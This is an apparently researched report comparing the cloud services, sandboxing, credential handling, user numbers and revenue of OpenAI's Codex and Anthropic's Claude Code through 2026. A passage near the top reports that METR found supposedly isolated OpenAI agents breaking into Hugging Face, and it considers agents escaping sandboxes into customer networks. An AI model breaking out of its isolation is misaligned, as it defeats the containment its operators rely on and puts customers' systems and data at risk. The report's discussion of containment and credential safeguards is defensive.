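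Where the harness runs makes less difference. With Ona, it runs in the customer's environment. OpenAI also has a developer service in which OpenAI runs the harness and exchanges tool requests and results with a sandbox that may belong to the customer. Both arrangements must send the tool results to the model, so neither keeps code from the model's host.

Customers also still depend on Ona for coordination and identity. Their cloud provider accepts an environment's token because Ona has signed it. An intruder who gained control of Ona's signing keys might be able to get credentials for customers' systems without breaking into any customer's network. Narrow rules would limit the damage, so they are worth writing even for agents that have never misbehaved.

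Isolation can fail too. In August 2026, the evaluator METR reported that supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, the month before. Ona's separate virtual machines and Veto are sensible precautions, but no vendor can promise that they will always work. If they fail, running agents in the customer's own cloud also shifts the greatest exposure from the vendor to the customer. An agent that escapes from a vendor's sandbox is first on the vendor's network, while one that escapes inside a bank may be close to the bank's live databases. The bank therefore needs to keep the agents' part of its network separate from those databases, which Ona can't do for it.

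## How did the cloud services behind Codex and Claude Code compare during 2026?

When OpenAI announced the Ona deal in June 2026, both companies could already run a coding agent on their own servers while the customer's laptop was shut. OpenAI's service was more mature. Anthropic was ahead in running agents inside a customer's own systems, the ability OpenAI stressed when it explained the purchase, but it offered this only as a beta for developers building their own agents. By December, OpenAI had rebuilt its hosted service, and Anthropic had extended its support for running agents inside customers' systems to Claude Code.

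### Codex in June

OpenAI launched its cloud agent in May 2025 and declared Codex generally available that October. Willison's *OpenAI Codex* described two modes on launch day. If the user asked a question about the code, Codex fetched a read-only copy of the repository and started quickly. If the user wanted a change, Codex built a full environment where it could run tests, and returned the changed lines after about 8 to 10 minutes.

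At the end of May 2026, less than two weeks before the deal, a Codex customer had to configure a GitHub repository and branch, a setup script, variables and secrets, and a network access policy (Vaughan, 2026, *Codex Cloud Environments*). Codex ran the script before it started the agent, and OpenAI cached the finished setup. A later task could start from the cached copy and run only a shorter maintenance script to update the project's packages (Vaughan, 2026, *Codex Cloud Environment Configuration*).

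Each environment belonged to one repository, so the retailer upgrading a pricing library in 50 repositories would have needed 50 environments. OpenAI automated part of the setup work before it announced agent-built environments in September. In May it told business customers that Codex would optimise an environment's setup by reviewing the code base.

Controlling Codex from a phone was newer. In May, OpenAI announced on its developer forum a preview of Codex in the ChatGPT mobile app. According to *From Prompt to Droplet* (Vaughan, 2026), Codex Remote, which lets the phone direct an agent on another machine, became generally available on 25 June, two weeks after the Ona announcement. The user approves the agent's actions on the phone while a Mac, a Windows machine or a rented server does the work, so the feature helps most when that machine is always on.

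A company could also put Codex on a machine in its own cloud account. OpenAI's *Codex for (almost) everything* (2026), published in April, described an update that let the Codex app connect to remote development machines over SSH, the standard way to log in to another computer. The customer had to create the machine, secure it and clean up afterwards. In July, before the Ona deal closed, Vaughan described a plugin that rents a server from the hosting company DigitalOcean and connects it to Codex during a conversation. That suits one developer with a long task, but a bank with thousands of developers would still need a way to manage their machines and permissions.

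### Anthropic's hosted agents in June

Anthropic launched Claude Code on the web in October 2025, five months after OpenAI launched its cloud agent. The user connects a GitHub account and describes a task in the browser. Anthropic starts a separate virtual machine for each task, and the agent puts its changes in a new branch (a separate line of edits) for the user to review. VentureBeat reported at the launch that users could run several sessions at once and redirect Claude partway through. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments* still labelled the service a research preview.

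Anthropic protected users' GitHub logins more strictly than it limited access to their repositories. It keeps the login outside the virtual machine and sends requests to GitHub through a go-between server called a proxy, so the agent can't print the login in a log or send it to anyone. Anthropic's *Claude Code on the web* also said the proxy would limit Claude to authorised repositories. But according to Classmethod's *What I learned from using Claude Code on the web*, a developer found in June that these included every repository the connected GitHub account could open, even if the user had selected only a few when installing Claude's GitHub app. A retailer that wanted to keep Claude away from its payment code, for example, would have to restrict the account's access on GitHub. Ona's broad GitHub permissions created a similar problem.

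Anthropic had two other ways to keep Claude Code working while developers were away from their desks. Remote Control let a developer use a phone or browser to follow and steer a session running on their own computer, much like Codex Remote. Routines started cloud sessions automatically, for example when something happened on GitHub. According to *Claude Code Cloud Architecture* (2026), a set of outside research notes from April, each run of a routine was a new session with no memory of the last one. A routine that checked the retailer's packages every night would have to save its findings somewhere or rediscover them the next night.

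The same notes advised users to wait for a dedicated secrets store instead of putting long-lived passwords in a cloud environment's variables, where anyone who could edit the environment could read them. They also warned that Bun, whose purchase Anthropic had announced four months earlier, didn't work in cloud sessions because it couldn't get through the security proxy. These are one outsider's working notes, so the details may be wrong, but they are consistent with Anthropic still calling the service a preview.

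### Managed Agents and the customer's own machines

Claude Managed Agents, Anthropic's third hosted service, was for companies that wanted to build agents into their own products. It entered public beta on 8 April 2026, according to notes by dsebastien, who compares it to a version of Claude Code that other programs can call. Developers get a ready-made harness, a sandbox and a record of each session. The retailer could use it to build an agent that investigates refund complaints for its support staff, who would not see Claude Code.

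On 9 June, two days before the Ona announcement, Anthropic added scheduled runs to Managed Agents and let agents use keys from a vault. Customers no longer needed their own scheduler or store for secrets.

An earlier addition has more bearing on the purchase. On 19 May, Anthropic released a public beta of self-hosted sandboxes for Managed Agents, according to claudekit's *Claude Managed Agents*. They work in four steps:

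1. The developer creates a session, and Anthropic puts it in a queue.
2. A program on the customer's machines, called a worker, takes the session from the queue.
3. The model runs on Anthropic's side and requests a tool, such as a command that runs tests.
4. The worker executes the command on the customer's machine and sends back the output, and the last two steps repeat until the agent finishes.

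The files, running programs and network connections stay with the customer, although command output still goes to the model, as it does with Ona. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* announced MCP tunnels at the same time, as a research preview. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard way to connect agents to tools and data. A tunnel lets an agent in Anthropic's cloud query, say, the retailer's order database through an MCP server inside the retailer's network. The customer's side opens the connection, so the firewall doesn't have to admit incoming traffic.

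Anthropic had a form of customer-controlled execution 23 days before OpenAI agreed to buy Ona, which specialised in it. But a programmer at a bank couldn't simply use Claude Code on the web to send a task to the bank's own servers. The bank would first have had to build an agent with Managed Agents. Ona already had a finished product for this, and its large customers were using it.

### How the new Codex Cloud prepares an environment

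OpenAI announced a new Codex Cloud on 29 September 2026 at DevDay, its annual developer conference. *DevDay 2026 の振り返り* (OpenAI, 2026), the Japanese version of the company's recap, includes it among more than 20 launches. Codex's cloud tasks had been able to keep running after users closed their laptops since 2025, although VeitB (2026), in OpenAI's developer forum post *Meet the all new Codex Cloud*, told users that they could "finally close your laptop now". OpenAI had changed how environments were prepared and how devices were linked, so that a user could start a task on a computer and steer it from a phone.

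Developers wanted this link. A thread on the same forum about controlling the terminal version of Codex from a phone had about 51,000 views, 13 times as many as a thread about the new Codex app. One of the first replies to VeitB asked OpenAI to connect the terminal version to the cloud properly, so that users wouldn't have to hand tasks over. On 13 November, OpenAI released a version of the terminal tool with "richer Cloud conversations", according to Releasebot's *Codex Updates & Release Notes*, which may partly meet that request.

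CodeReport Global's *OpenAI Codex Cloud* (2026), a guide based on OpenAI's documentation, explains how a customer creates an environment. Suppose the retailer wants an environment for its baskets, its refunds and the pricing library they share. An engineer selects the three repositories, which the old service would have put in three environments. Codex reads the code to work out which version of Python, packages and services, such as a database, it needs. It then prepares and tests the environment.

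If Codex can't install a package because it lacks access to the retailer's private package store, the engineer has to supply that access. Codex writes a report on the setup, an install script that fetches the packages, and a "start skill" with instructions for starting the database and checking that it is ready. The engineer reviews these, fixes anything unfinished, then saves and publishes the environment. The tests check only the environment, so an agent's later changes still need review.

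Each new task gets its own workspace, which starts as a copy of the published environment's files. If two agents change the same function, someone has to reconcile the two versions later. A task keeps its files between sessions, including uncommitted edits and any tools the agent has installed.

Suppose the engineer publishes the environment again on Tuesday with a newer version of Python. Tasks that start on Wednesday use the new version, while a task from Monday continues with the old one. This protects long tasks from changes while they run, but an agent may spend days testing against a version that the rest of the team no longer uses. OpenAI recommends committing important work to the repository rather than relying on the task's saved files.

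The owner can share a published environment with the rest of the company. Colleagues can start their own tasks from it but can't see the owner's tasks or edit the environment. But they may be able to use credentials the owner left in it, so CodeReport Global advises checking the files and shared credentials before sharing it.

Codex Cloud reached customers gradually. OpenAI listed it for Plus, Pro, Business, Healthcare, Education and Enterprise plans, but a week after the launch Tailscale, which makes private networking software, warned that some paying users might not have it yet. There is little evidence so far on how well it works. Willison (2026) mentions in *OpenAI DevDay 2026 live blog* that he tried to build a small tool with Codex Cloud on a phone on the way to the conference, ran into problems and switched to Claude Code on the web. That was before the keynote, so his experience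 is better evidence about the old service, or about launch-day disruption, than about the product OpenAI was about to announce.

### Secrets and private networks

The old Codex service deleted secrets before the agent started, so the agent couldn't use them. The new one has "network secrets", which an agent can use without reading them. A program in the environment gets a placeholder instead of the real secret. When the program sends the placeholder to a website that the customer has approved, a proxy outside the environment replaces it with the secret. If the agent accidentally prints its credentials in a log, only the placeholder appears there.

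The replacement works only for HTTPS, the encrypted protocol of the web, on its usual port. That covers most online services but not a typical database login, because databases such as PostgreSQL have their own protocols. For its staging database, the retailer would probably have to put the password in an ordinary environment variable, where the agent could read it. Hiding a key also doesn't stop an agent from misusing it. An agent with permission to issue refunds could send a hundred wrong ones without seeing the key, so the retailer would still have to limit what the key allows.

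A customer can restrict network access to the sites that programmers download packages from, or to a list of approved domains, and a company's administrators can impose tighter limits on everyone.

Codex Cloud can also join a private network through Tailscale, the only such service it supported at launch. Tailscale's staff did not know about this in advance. After the launch, a Tailscale engineer asked colleagues whether they had worked with OpenAI on it, and nobody could confirm it. OpenAI had used the same software as any other customer.

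To set it up, the customer creates a key in Tailscale and gives it to Codex Cloud. The virtual machine for each new task uses the key to join the company's network, and Tailscale removes the machine after it goes offline. Codex can then reach internal websites and test services, and other services through a proxy. It can't use SSH, and nothing in the company's network can open a connection to the agent.

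Many companies still use Tailscale's default rules, which let every device connect to every other, so Codex could reach almost everything on their networks. Tailscale recommends labelling the agents' machines and writing narrower rules for them. Its more expensive plans can also log connections. These logs belong to the customer, so they are a useful check on the agent's own account of what it did.

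This arrangement reverses Ona's design, since the agent's machine stays in OpenAI's cloud and connects to the customer's network from there. That may be enough for the retailer, whose agents mainly need to reach a test database, and it is much less work than installing a runner. It doesn't help a bank that forbids copies of its code on anyone else's servers.

### Does Codex Cloud use Ona's technology?

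Neither VeitB's announcement nor CodeReport Global's guide mentions Ona. The dates don't suggest that Ona contributed much to Codex Cloud either. OpenAI completed the purchase on 10 August and announced Codex Cloud 50 days later, and the two companies had to stay independent until the purchase closed. Ona's engineers could have helped finish the product in seven weeks, but replacing its underlying systems in that time would have been much harder.

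OpenAI probably built most of Codex Cloud itself, although the service resembles Ona's. Both prepare an environment once, save it and give each task a fresh copy, which Ona calls starting from a prebuild. But the old Codex service already cached finished setups, and Anthropic's cloud environments have caching too, so OpenAI didn't need Ona for the idea. Codex Cloud also lacks the feature that set Ona apart, running tasks in the customer's own cloud, because its tasks run on OpenAI's machines.

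Companies that want to run OpenAI's agent on their own machines have other options. One is Ona's product, which can run the Codex harness in the customer's cloud account. Another is the Agents API, a service for developers that OpenAI had opened by 10 September. OpenAI's *Agents API* describes it as a way to build durable cloud agents with a Codex harness that OpenAI manages. The service is the counterpart of Claude Managed Agents and handles the customer's machines in nearly the same way.

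In OpenAI's *Self-hosted sandboxes*, the counterpart of Anthropic's worker is a small program called the executor, which reconnects to OpenAI if the connection drops. Every session needs its own executor. Agents that share an environment can read each other's files and credentials, so OpenAI tells customers to separate agents by user or workload. Ona automatically gives each task its own virtual machine.

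Customers who don't want to build sandboxes can rent them. OpenAI lists ten providers, not including Ona, which it already owned. Seven of them, including Cloudflare, Modal and Vercel, are also among the eleven that Anthropic lists for Managed Agents. A company that rents from one of the seven could switch between the two agents without changing sandbox providers, but it would have to replace the program that connects the sandbox to OpenAI or Anthropic.

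For passwords, OpenAI recommends a credential broker, which adds the password to approved requests outside the sandbox, much as Codex Cloud's proxy does. The hosted version of the Agents API is less convenient than Codex Cloud in one way, because each new session has to go through setup. OpenAI says the API's reusable templates save an environment's settings but not a working copy of it.

*OpenAI年度发布会实录* (赛博禅心, 2026) reports that at DevDay OpenAI also announced Bedrock Managed Agents, a joint service with Amazon Web Services, and said it was making the harness behind Codex and ChatGPT Work open source. With the code open, a company can inspect the harness and run it wherever it likes, but it still needs a model and someone to operate the machines.

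### Claude Code on the customer's machines

Anthropic began competing more directly with Ona in the second half of the year. *Run Claude Code sessions on your own compute* describes its self-hosted environments for Claude Code, which were in public beta by November. Developers open Claude Code on the web, phone or desktop as usual and pick their company's environment from a list. The session then runs inside the company's network, close to its databases and internal tools. Unlike with Managed Agents in June, a company doesn't have to build its own agent.

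As in Ona's design, a program called a runner does the work on the customer's side. Anthropic places each session in a queue, and a runner with spare capacity claims it, copies the repository and starts Claude Code. The runner opens every connection, so Anthropic never has to connect into the customer's network.

Each runner works for one person at a time. If an engineer at the retailer starts five sessions, one runner can handle all five, provided the retailer has set the runner's capacity high enough. But 30 engineers working at once need 30 runners. This wastes some capacity but keeps each developer's code separate from the others'. When the sessions end, the runner shuts down by default, and the retailer's own systems can restart it with an empty disk for someone else.

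A runner checks in with Anthropic regularly. If the runner's machine fails, Anthropic waits about 60 seconds before treating the session as abandoned, and may need several more minutes to pass it to another runner. The conversation is kept because Anthropic stores the transcript. Edits that the agent hadn't sent to GitHub are probably lost, because each runner starts with a fresh copy of the repository. Ona's separate data disk would preserve them.

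The transcript also limits how private a self-hosted session can be. The full copy of the code, the finished programs and the secrets stay on the customer's machines, but prompts, answers and tool results, including any code that Claude reads, go to Anthropic. The conversation still goes to Anthropic even if the customer sends its model requests to Amazon's Bedrock or Google's cloud, so this setup would break the rules of a bank that trusts only Amazon with its code.

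Anthropic also excludes customers with a zero data retention agreement, under which it doesn't keep their data. These customers are among the most likely to want an agent on their own machines. Those that build their own agents have an alternative. Anthropic's *Self-hosted sandboxes* names only one version of Managed Agents that qualifies for zero retention, the one that runs entirely on the customer's infrastructure.

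Anthropic recommends its hosted service to most companies. Those that host Claude Code themselves have to build and update the runners' software image, operate the machines and control the network, and Anthropic tells them to assign engineers to this permanently. Gitpod's early customers struggled with the same work. In return, companies that self-host can customize a lot. For example, their engineers can add scripts that issue separate credentials for each session, so a stolen key would give access only to what one task needed.

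Anthropic improved its hosted service too. By 2 December, Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments* no longer called cloud sessions a research preview. It also described network secrets, which sessions can use but not read. Codex Cloud had the same idea under the same name, and the addition gave Anthropic's users the secrets store they had lacked in April. For larger jobs, Anthropic added projects, in which Claude starts several cloud sessions and keeps track of them. The retailer could describe its library upgrade once and have Claude divide up the work.

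### June and December side by side

The table covers each company's coding agent and developer service. The December entries for Codex describe Codex Cloud as it was when OpenAI launched it in the autumn.

| | Codex, June | Claude, June | Codex, December | Claude, December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence | Cloud tasks continue with the laptop off | Cloud sessions continue with the laptop off | Each task also keeps its files and installed tools | Users can resume a session from another device |
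| Place of execution | OpenAI's cloud, or a machine the customer connects | Anthropic's cloud; customer's machines for Managed Agents only (beta) | OpenAI's cloud; customer's machines through Ona or the Agents API | Anthropic's cloud; customer's machines for Claude Code and Managed Agents (both beta) |
| Credentials | Codex deletes secrets before the agent starts | A proxy holds the GitHub login; the agent can read other keys | A proxy adds secrets to approved web requests | The agent can use network secrets without seeing them |
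| Logging | Changed lines for review | Live progress and a session history | Changed files and test results; connection logs through Tailscale | Anthropic stores the transcript, even for self-hosted sessions |
| Parallel agents | Yes, with one repository per environment | Yes, with one virtual machine per task | Yes, with several repositories per environment | Yes, and Claude can start and track the sessions |
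| Availability | Plus plan and above | Research preview on paid plans | Plus plan and above, in stages | Paid plans; self-hosted Claude Code on Team and Enterprise only |

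## How many people used Codex and Claude Code?

OpenAI counted about 600,000 weekly Codex users at the start of 2026. In late September it counted more than 35 million weekly users, but that figure also includes the office agent ChatGPT Work. Anthropic said how fast Claude Code was growing, but it had not published its number of users by June and doesn't seem to have done so since.

### Codex from January to June

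Codex had roughly 600,000 weekly users at the start of the year, according to the company blog Digital Applied (2026). On 2 February OpenAI released a Codex app for the Mac. LatestLY reported that people downloaded the app more than a million times in its first week, that weekly users initially grew by 60% a week, and that their number had more than tripled since New Year, according to Altman.

Codex gained users partly because of the app and partly because people could try it without paying for one of the more expensive plans. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), a study of Codex use by OpenAI staff and academics, includes a chart showing that OpenAI opened Codex to its Free and Go plans at the time of the Mac launch.

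Codex reached 3 million weekly users in early April and 4 million two weeks later, according to Neowin's *OpenAI's Codex hits 4 million weekly active users*. Digital Applied dates the 4 million announcement to 21 April and calls these users "developers", but OpenAI was counting everyone who used Codex. On 2 June, OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) reported more than 5 million weekly users.

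Codex took two weeks to gain its fourth million users and six weeks to gain its fifth. OpenAI announced 6 million on 12 July, nearly six weeks after it announced 5 million. So Codex was probably growing more slowly when OpenAI agreed to buy Ona on 11 June than in April. This timing is a little rough, because a company can pass a milestone some days before announcing it.

Reports of Codex's growth in this period give very different percentages, but they all end at 5 million:

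- When it announced the Ona deal, OpenAI said that weekly use was up 400% from "earlier this year". A 400% rise means five times as many users, so the starting point was about 1 million.
- On 2 June OpenAI said that the number had grown more than sixfold since the launch of the desktop app. Five million divided by six is about 830,000, so Codex had roughly that many users on 2 February.
- 虎嗅网's *被骂了一年的Codex，怎么突然爆了？* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site Huxiu, gave a rise of 730% from about 600,000 at the beginning of the year. That means 8.3 times as many users, which again comes to 5 million.

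The three claims fit together if Codex had 600,000 users at New Year, 830,000 when the app came out and 1 million a few days later. At 60% growth a week, going from 830,000 to 1 million would have taken about three days. Johnston and colleagues describe growth of "more than fivefold" between 1 January and 1 June, which is less precise but consistent with the other claims.

### Four milestones in four days

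OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models and ChatGPT Work on 9 July and announced a new milestone almost every day over the following week. Sources disagree on the dates, partly because Beijing is 15 hours ahead of San Francisco in summer.

Codex reached 6 million users on 12 July and 7 million about 24 hours later, according to 董's report for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, *单周暴涨2.5倍、5个月涨了7倍！OpenAI的Codex用户已突破800万*. 董 dates the 8 million mark to "Sunday", which can't be right because 12 July was itself a Sunday.

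*每天增长100万用户，Codex总算扬眉吐气了* (2026), from the Chinese news site Ifeng (凤凰网), gives more precise times. At 3 a.m. on 15 July Beijing time (noon on 14 July in San Francisco), OpenAI reset users' limits to mark 8 million users. Sottiaux, the head of Codex, announced 9 million on 16 July Beijing time, before the article came out at 1:20 p.m., when it was still the evening of 15 July in San Francisco. The four announcements therefore fell on about 12, 13, 14 and 15 July, San Francisco time. Sottiaux said the last one was late because the team had been busy keeping the service stable.

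We have such exact dates because OpenAI tied the milestones to a reward. According to Digital Applied, Altman promised to reset usage limits at every additional million users, up to 10 million. That gave OpenAI a reason to announce each million and users a reason to watch for it. After 10 million, the announcements became much less frequent.

董's headline also mentions 2.5-fold growth in a single week. Altman was describing how much people used the agents, not the number of users. There were already more than 5 million users in June, so 8 million was at most 1.6 times as many. If both figures are right, the average user was also doing considerably more with the agents than a week earlier. This isn't surprising, because OpenAI had temporarily lifted the five-hour limit on several paid plans.

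### What OpenAI counted from July

The July figures combined Codex and ChatGPT Work. 凤凰网 complained that OpenAI had not explained what period "active" covered or what a person had to do to count as active. 董 described the same totals as weekly. That is probably right, since OpenAI had used weekly counts all year, but it is still unclear what counted as use.

The new total combined at least three groups: people who already used Codex, programmers who had just started, and ChatGPT users who tried the new Work mode for a memo or a spreadsheet. Codex and Work were both inside the ChatGPT desktop app, so people who already had the app could now use an agent without installing anything else. 凤凰网 pointed out that outsiders could not tell how large each group was.

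On 21 July OpenAI announced that the two products had 10 million users, nearly double the number at the beginning of the month, according to 鲍's *OpenAI智能体用户突破1000万，ChatGPT Work发布后需求翻倍*. 鲍 attributes the rise directly to the launch of ChatGPT Work. If that is right, many of the new users probably weren't using the products to write code.

The next milestone, 20 million, came a month later, but reports differ on what it covers. On 22 August, 虎嗅网's *Codex开始“反杀”Claude Code了吗？* (2026) reported that Sottiaux had confirmed the day before that Codex had more than 20 million active users that week. It also cited internal OpenAI data, obtained by the American broadcaster CNBC, showing about 20 million weekly users for the company's coding and work agents combined.

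The figure probably covers both products. If both statements were literally true, almost everyone who used ChatGPT Work would also have used Codex in the same week, which is hard to believe of a product for office workers. Sottiaux more likely meant "Codex" as shorthand for the combined total, which OpenAI had been announcing since July and used again in September.

The latest figure is from DevDay on 29 September, where OpenAI said ChatGPT Work and Codex had more than 35 million weekly users, according to *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026), a report on the Chinese portal Sina (新浪网).

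| Date in 2026 | Weekly users | Products in the count |
|---|---|---|
| Start of January | About 0.6 million | Codex |
| 2 February | About 0.8 million (calculated) | Codex |
| Early April | 3 million | Codex |
| 21 April | 4 million | Codex |
| 2 June | More than 5 million | Codex |
| About 12 July | 6 million | Codex and ChatGPT Work |
| About 13 July | 7 million | Codex and ChatGPT Work |
| 14 July | 8 million | Codex and ChatGPT Work |
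| 15 July | 9 million | Codex and ChatGPT Work |
| 21 July | 10 million | Codex and ChatGPT Work |
| About 21 August | About 20 million | Probably Codex and ChatGPT Work |
| 29 September | More than 35 million | Codex and ChatGPT Work |

The figures in this table are not a continuous record of Codex's growth. The rise from 0.6 million to 5 million is for Codex alone, which OpenAI opened to more people during that period. The rise from 6 million to 35 million is for OpenAI's agents as a group, and Codex's share of it could be large or small.

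ChatGPT had a much larger audience, with more than 900 million weekly users in July and more than 1.2 billion at the end of September. The agents' combined total equaled about 1% of that number in July and 3% in September. OpenAI could therefore add millions of agent users by persuading a small fraction of the people who already used ChatGPT.

### How many users were developers?

On 2 June OpenAI said that developers were still the largest group of Codex users. Knowledge workers, such as analysts and marketers, made up about 20%, and OpenAI said their number was growing more than three times as fast as that of developers. Twenty percent of 5 million users is 1 million, consistent with OpenAI's count of people using Codex outside software development.

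According to Johnston and colleagues, OpenAI sorts people into such groups using an automated classifier that labels each of a user's requests as software development, other work or personal use. OpenAI then puts the user in the group with the most requests over the previous 30 days. If two groups tie, the most recent request decides.

This method classifies people by what they ask for, whatever their job. An accountant who mostly asks Codex for small programs to tidy up invoices may therefore count as a developer rather than a knowledge worker. The researchers checked the labels against the job titles of a small sample of OpenAI employees. The classifier put more than 90% of the engineers and more than 90% of the sales staff in the expected group, but it may do worse at companies where jobs are less clearly divided.

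If the June figure uses the same three groups, more than a fifth of users weren't developers, because some of the remaining 80% used Codex mainly for hobbies, education or their own finances.

The study also found that fewer than 1% of active users on personal ChatGPT plans had used Codex in the 28 days to 11 June, compared with 17.3% on business plans. The personal figure is consistent with OpenAI's public totals, since 5 million Codex users is about 0.6% of 900 million ChatGPT users.

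The few people who used Codex used it heavily. Johnston and colleagues measured this in output tokens, the small pieces of text that a model produces. On personal plans, fewer than 1 in 100 people used Codex, but it produced 16.5% of the combined output of ChatGPT and Codex. On business plans, it produced 63.3%.

The same pattern appears among engineers at OpenAI's business customers. The average engineer got 26.8% of their output from Codex, but Codex accounted for 88.3% of these engineers' combined output. Many engineers hardly used it, while a smaller number ran it for long stretches. In legal departments, the figures were 1.9% and 17.6%.

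Some people counted as Codex users may only have asked it a question. In the week before 11 June, about 60% of Codex turns (a turn is one request and the agent's work on it) involved an outside tool, such as a command that runs tests. In the rest, Codex answered much as a chatbot would. But more than 10% of Codex users ran at least three agents at once at some point each week.

The tasks were also getting longer. The researchers had a model estimate how long each request would take an experienced person, using a 0.1% sample of personal accounts whose owners allowed OpenAI to train on their data. The share of these users who sent at least one request estimated at more than eight hours of human work rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% by May 2026. The estimates are rough, and an agent may need much less time than a person. But the rise supports OpenAI's explanation that it bought Ona because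 Codex's most valuable work was starting to last for hours or days.

Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI says 98% of its employees now use Codex agents* that these numbers all come from OpenAI, and also reported a 137-fold increase in use by non-developers. The study measures such growth from August 2025, when very few non-developers can have used Codex, so a huge multiple could still mean a modest number of people.

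OpenAI had a commercial interest in publishing these numbers when it did. Constellation Research's *OpenAI touts broadening Codex usage with 5 million weekly active users* (2026) said the 2 June report was meant to win attention back from Claude, especially Cowork, and predicted competing headlines as both companies moved towards going public. This may explain why OpenAI chose broad measures that grow quickly, but it isn't a reason to think the totals are false.

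### The missing number for Claude Code

When Anthropic announced a $30 billion funding round in February, it said that the number of weekly active Claude Code users had doubled in the six weeks since 1 January (quoted in Willison, 2026), but it did not give the starting number. Codex was growing at a similar speed or faster, probably from a smaller base.

虎嗅网's June article comes closest to comparing absolute user numbers. It says, without giving a source, that Codex had fewer than 1 million weekly users in the first quarter, less than a quarter as many as Claude Code. The Codex figure could be true of January but not of the whole quarter, because Codex had 3 million users by early April.

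If the ratio was right at New Year, when Codex had about 600,000 users, Claude Code would have had more than 2.4 million. Anthropic's doubling would have taken it past 4.8 million by 12 February, a level Codex didn't reach until about the end of May. Codex could have overtaken Claude Code by the time of the Ona deal only if Claude Code had hardly grown all spring, which is unlikely given how quickly its revenue was rising. This estimate is rough because the ratio is unsourced.

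Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its sale of shares, became public on 26 October. The adoption figures in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026) cover customers and their spending, including 11,900 customers that spent more than $100,000. That figure can't be converted into a number of people, because one such customer may be a company with thousands of programmers or a small start-up that sends Claude a great deal of text.

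According to the prospectus, Cowork's adoption also "outpaced the adoption Claude Code achieved at the equivalent point". Cowork came out almost a year after Claude Code, when Anthropic was much better known and could offer the new product to people who already paid for Claude. One would therefore expect a faster start, and the comparison doesn't show how many people used either product.

Future figures may be even harder to interpret. In September Anthropic began merging Cowork with its chatbot, Claude.ai. According to the prospectus, users can now go from a simple question to a complex task in the same conversation. If Anthropic publishes a count of agent users, it will have to decide when a conversation becomes agent work. OpenAI created the same difficulty for itself in July.

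### Downloads, tracking data and business spending

Programmers can install Codex's terminal tool from npm, a public library of software packages that publishes its download numbers. Amplifying, which estimates demand for developer tools, found that Codex averaged 15.7 million downloads a week in the four weeks to 23 August.

Npm download counts are a poor measure of how many people use Codex. A company's servers may reinstall Codex every time they test a piece of code, so one programmer can cause hundreds of downloads without noticing. Between 30 April and 6 May, daily downloads jumped to between 30 and 50 times their usual level, then immediately fell back. Amplifying attributed the jump to automated traffic around a release. Codex was downloaded 130.5 million times in the peak week, when it had between 4 and 5 million users. The counts also exclude people who use Codex only in the desktop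 app, on the web or on a phone.

The trend from April to August is more useful than the spike. Amplifying's figures for the spike imply that normal downloads in late April were roughly 0.4 to 0.9 million a day, or 3 to 6.5 million a week. By August the weekly average was two and a half to five times as high. Some of that growth may also have come from automated downloads, but it suggests that use of the terminal tool, which is mainly for programmers, was still growing after OpenAI started including office users in its headline number.

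The data service TickerTrends found that Codex grew by 20.8% in the four weeks to 10 August and Claude Code by 5.2%, according to an August article by 虎嗅网. Claude Code had been far ahead between February and June, but its curve flattened for the first time in July.

TickerTrends' growth rate for Codex is much lower than that of OpenAI's own count, which rose 43%, from about 7 million on 13 July to 10 million on 21 July. This may be because TickerTrends tracks only Codex, while much of OpenAI's increase came from ChatGPT Work. If the number of Codex users had grown at TickerTrends' rate, Codex alone would have had fewer than 8.5 million users on 10 August, less than half of the 20 million that OpenAI reported later that month. TickerTrends may measure something other than users, though, so this calculation is a reason to doubt the 20 million figure but can't replace it.

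Ramp, which provides company payment cards, uses its customers' payments to estimate how many businesses pay for each AI supplier. AI Tool Briefing's *Anthropic's $965B IPO* reports that Ramp's index put Anthropic ahead of OpenAI in May. But the index covers everything the two companies sell, including chatbots. It also misses people who use a free plan or pay for themselves, and it can miss companies that buy Claude through their Amazon or Google cloud bill.

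PitchBook's (2026) analysis of Anthropic, dated 9 June, put Claude Code's share of enterprise coding at 54%. Market shares like this usually measure spending or the amount of work sent to a model, so the figure doesn't imply that 54% of programmers at large companies used Claude Code. It is consistent with Ramp's index.

### Who was ahead, and when?

Claude Code probably had more users than Codex at the start of 2026. The unsourced ratio and TickerTrends' curves both support this, but neither is good enough to estimate the difference.

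In May and June, Anthropic was ahead among businesses that paid for AI, and Claude Code appears to have been ahead in programming at large companies. When OpenAI announced the deal, it was therefore behind among the kinds of customers Ona served. Claude Code may well have had more users overall in June too, but the evidence for this is weaker.

By the end of September, OpenAI's agents probably had more weekly users than Anthropic's. Codex came with every ChatGPT plan, so OpenAI could offer its agents to more than a billion people, while Anthropic drew mostly on a much smaller pool of paying subscribers. To match OpenAI's 35 million, Claude Code and Cowork together would have needed about seven times as many users as the rough estimate of 4.8 million for Claude Code in February.

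That lead includes free users and people who never write code. Among professional programmers, Codex was probably gaining on Claude Code from July, but the available figures don't show whether it had overtaken Claude Code by December.

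## Which company earned more from its coding agent?

Anthropic probably earned more from Claude Code than OpenAI did from Codex in 2026, although there is little evidence after August. Anthropic published one revenue figure for Claude Code, in February. OpenAI has apparently published none for Codex, so any comparison depends on outside estimates.

### Claude Code from February to August

In February, Anthropic said that Claude Code's run-rate revenue had passed $2.5 billion. Sacra, a firm that researches technology companies, reported in its update *SOTA model nightclub hype cycle* (2026) that this was twice the level at the end of 2025 and that half of it came from businesses.

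| Date | Claude Code's run-rate revenue | Origin of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | $1.25 billion | Sacra |
| February 2026 | More than $2.5 billion | Anthropic |
| End of March | More than $6 billion | Probably TickerTrends |
| End of April | More than $10 billion | Probably TickerTrends |
| June | More than $14 billion | Probably TickerTrends |
| 13 July | $14.38 billion | TickerTrends |
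| 27 July | $14.35 billion | TickerTrends |
| 10 August | $15.12 billion | TickerTrends |

虎嗅网 gives no source for the March to June figures, but explains that TickerTrends started with Anthropic's February number and extrapolated using its own data. TickerTrends sells access to its tracking and doesn't appear to have published the data or the formula. Small errors in its monthly growth rates would compound, so the August figure isn't reliable to two decimal places.

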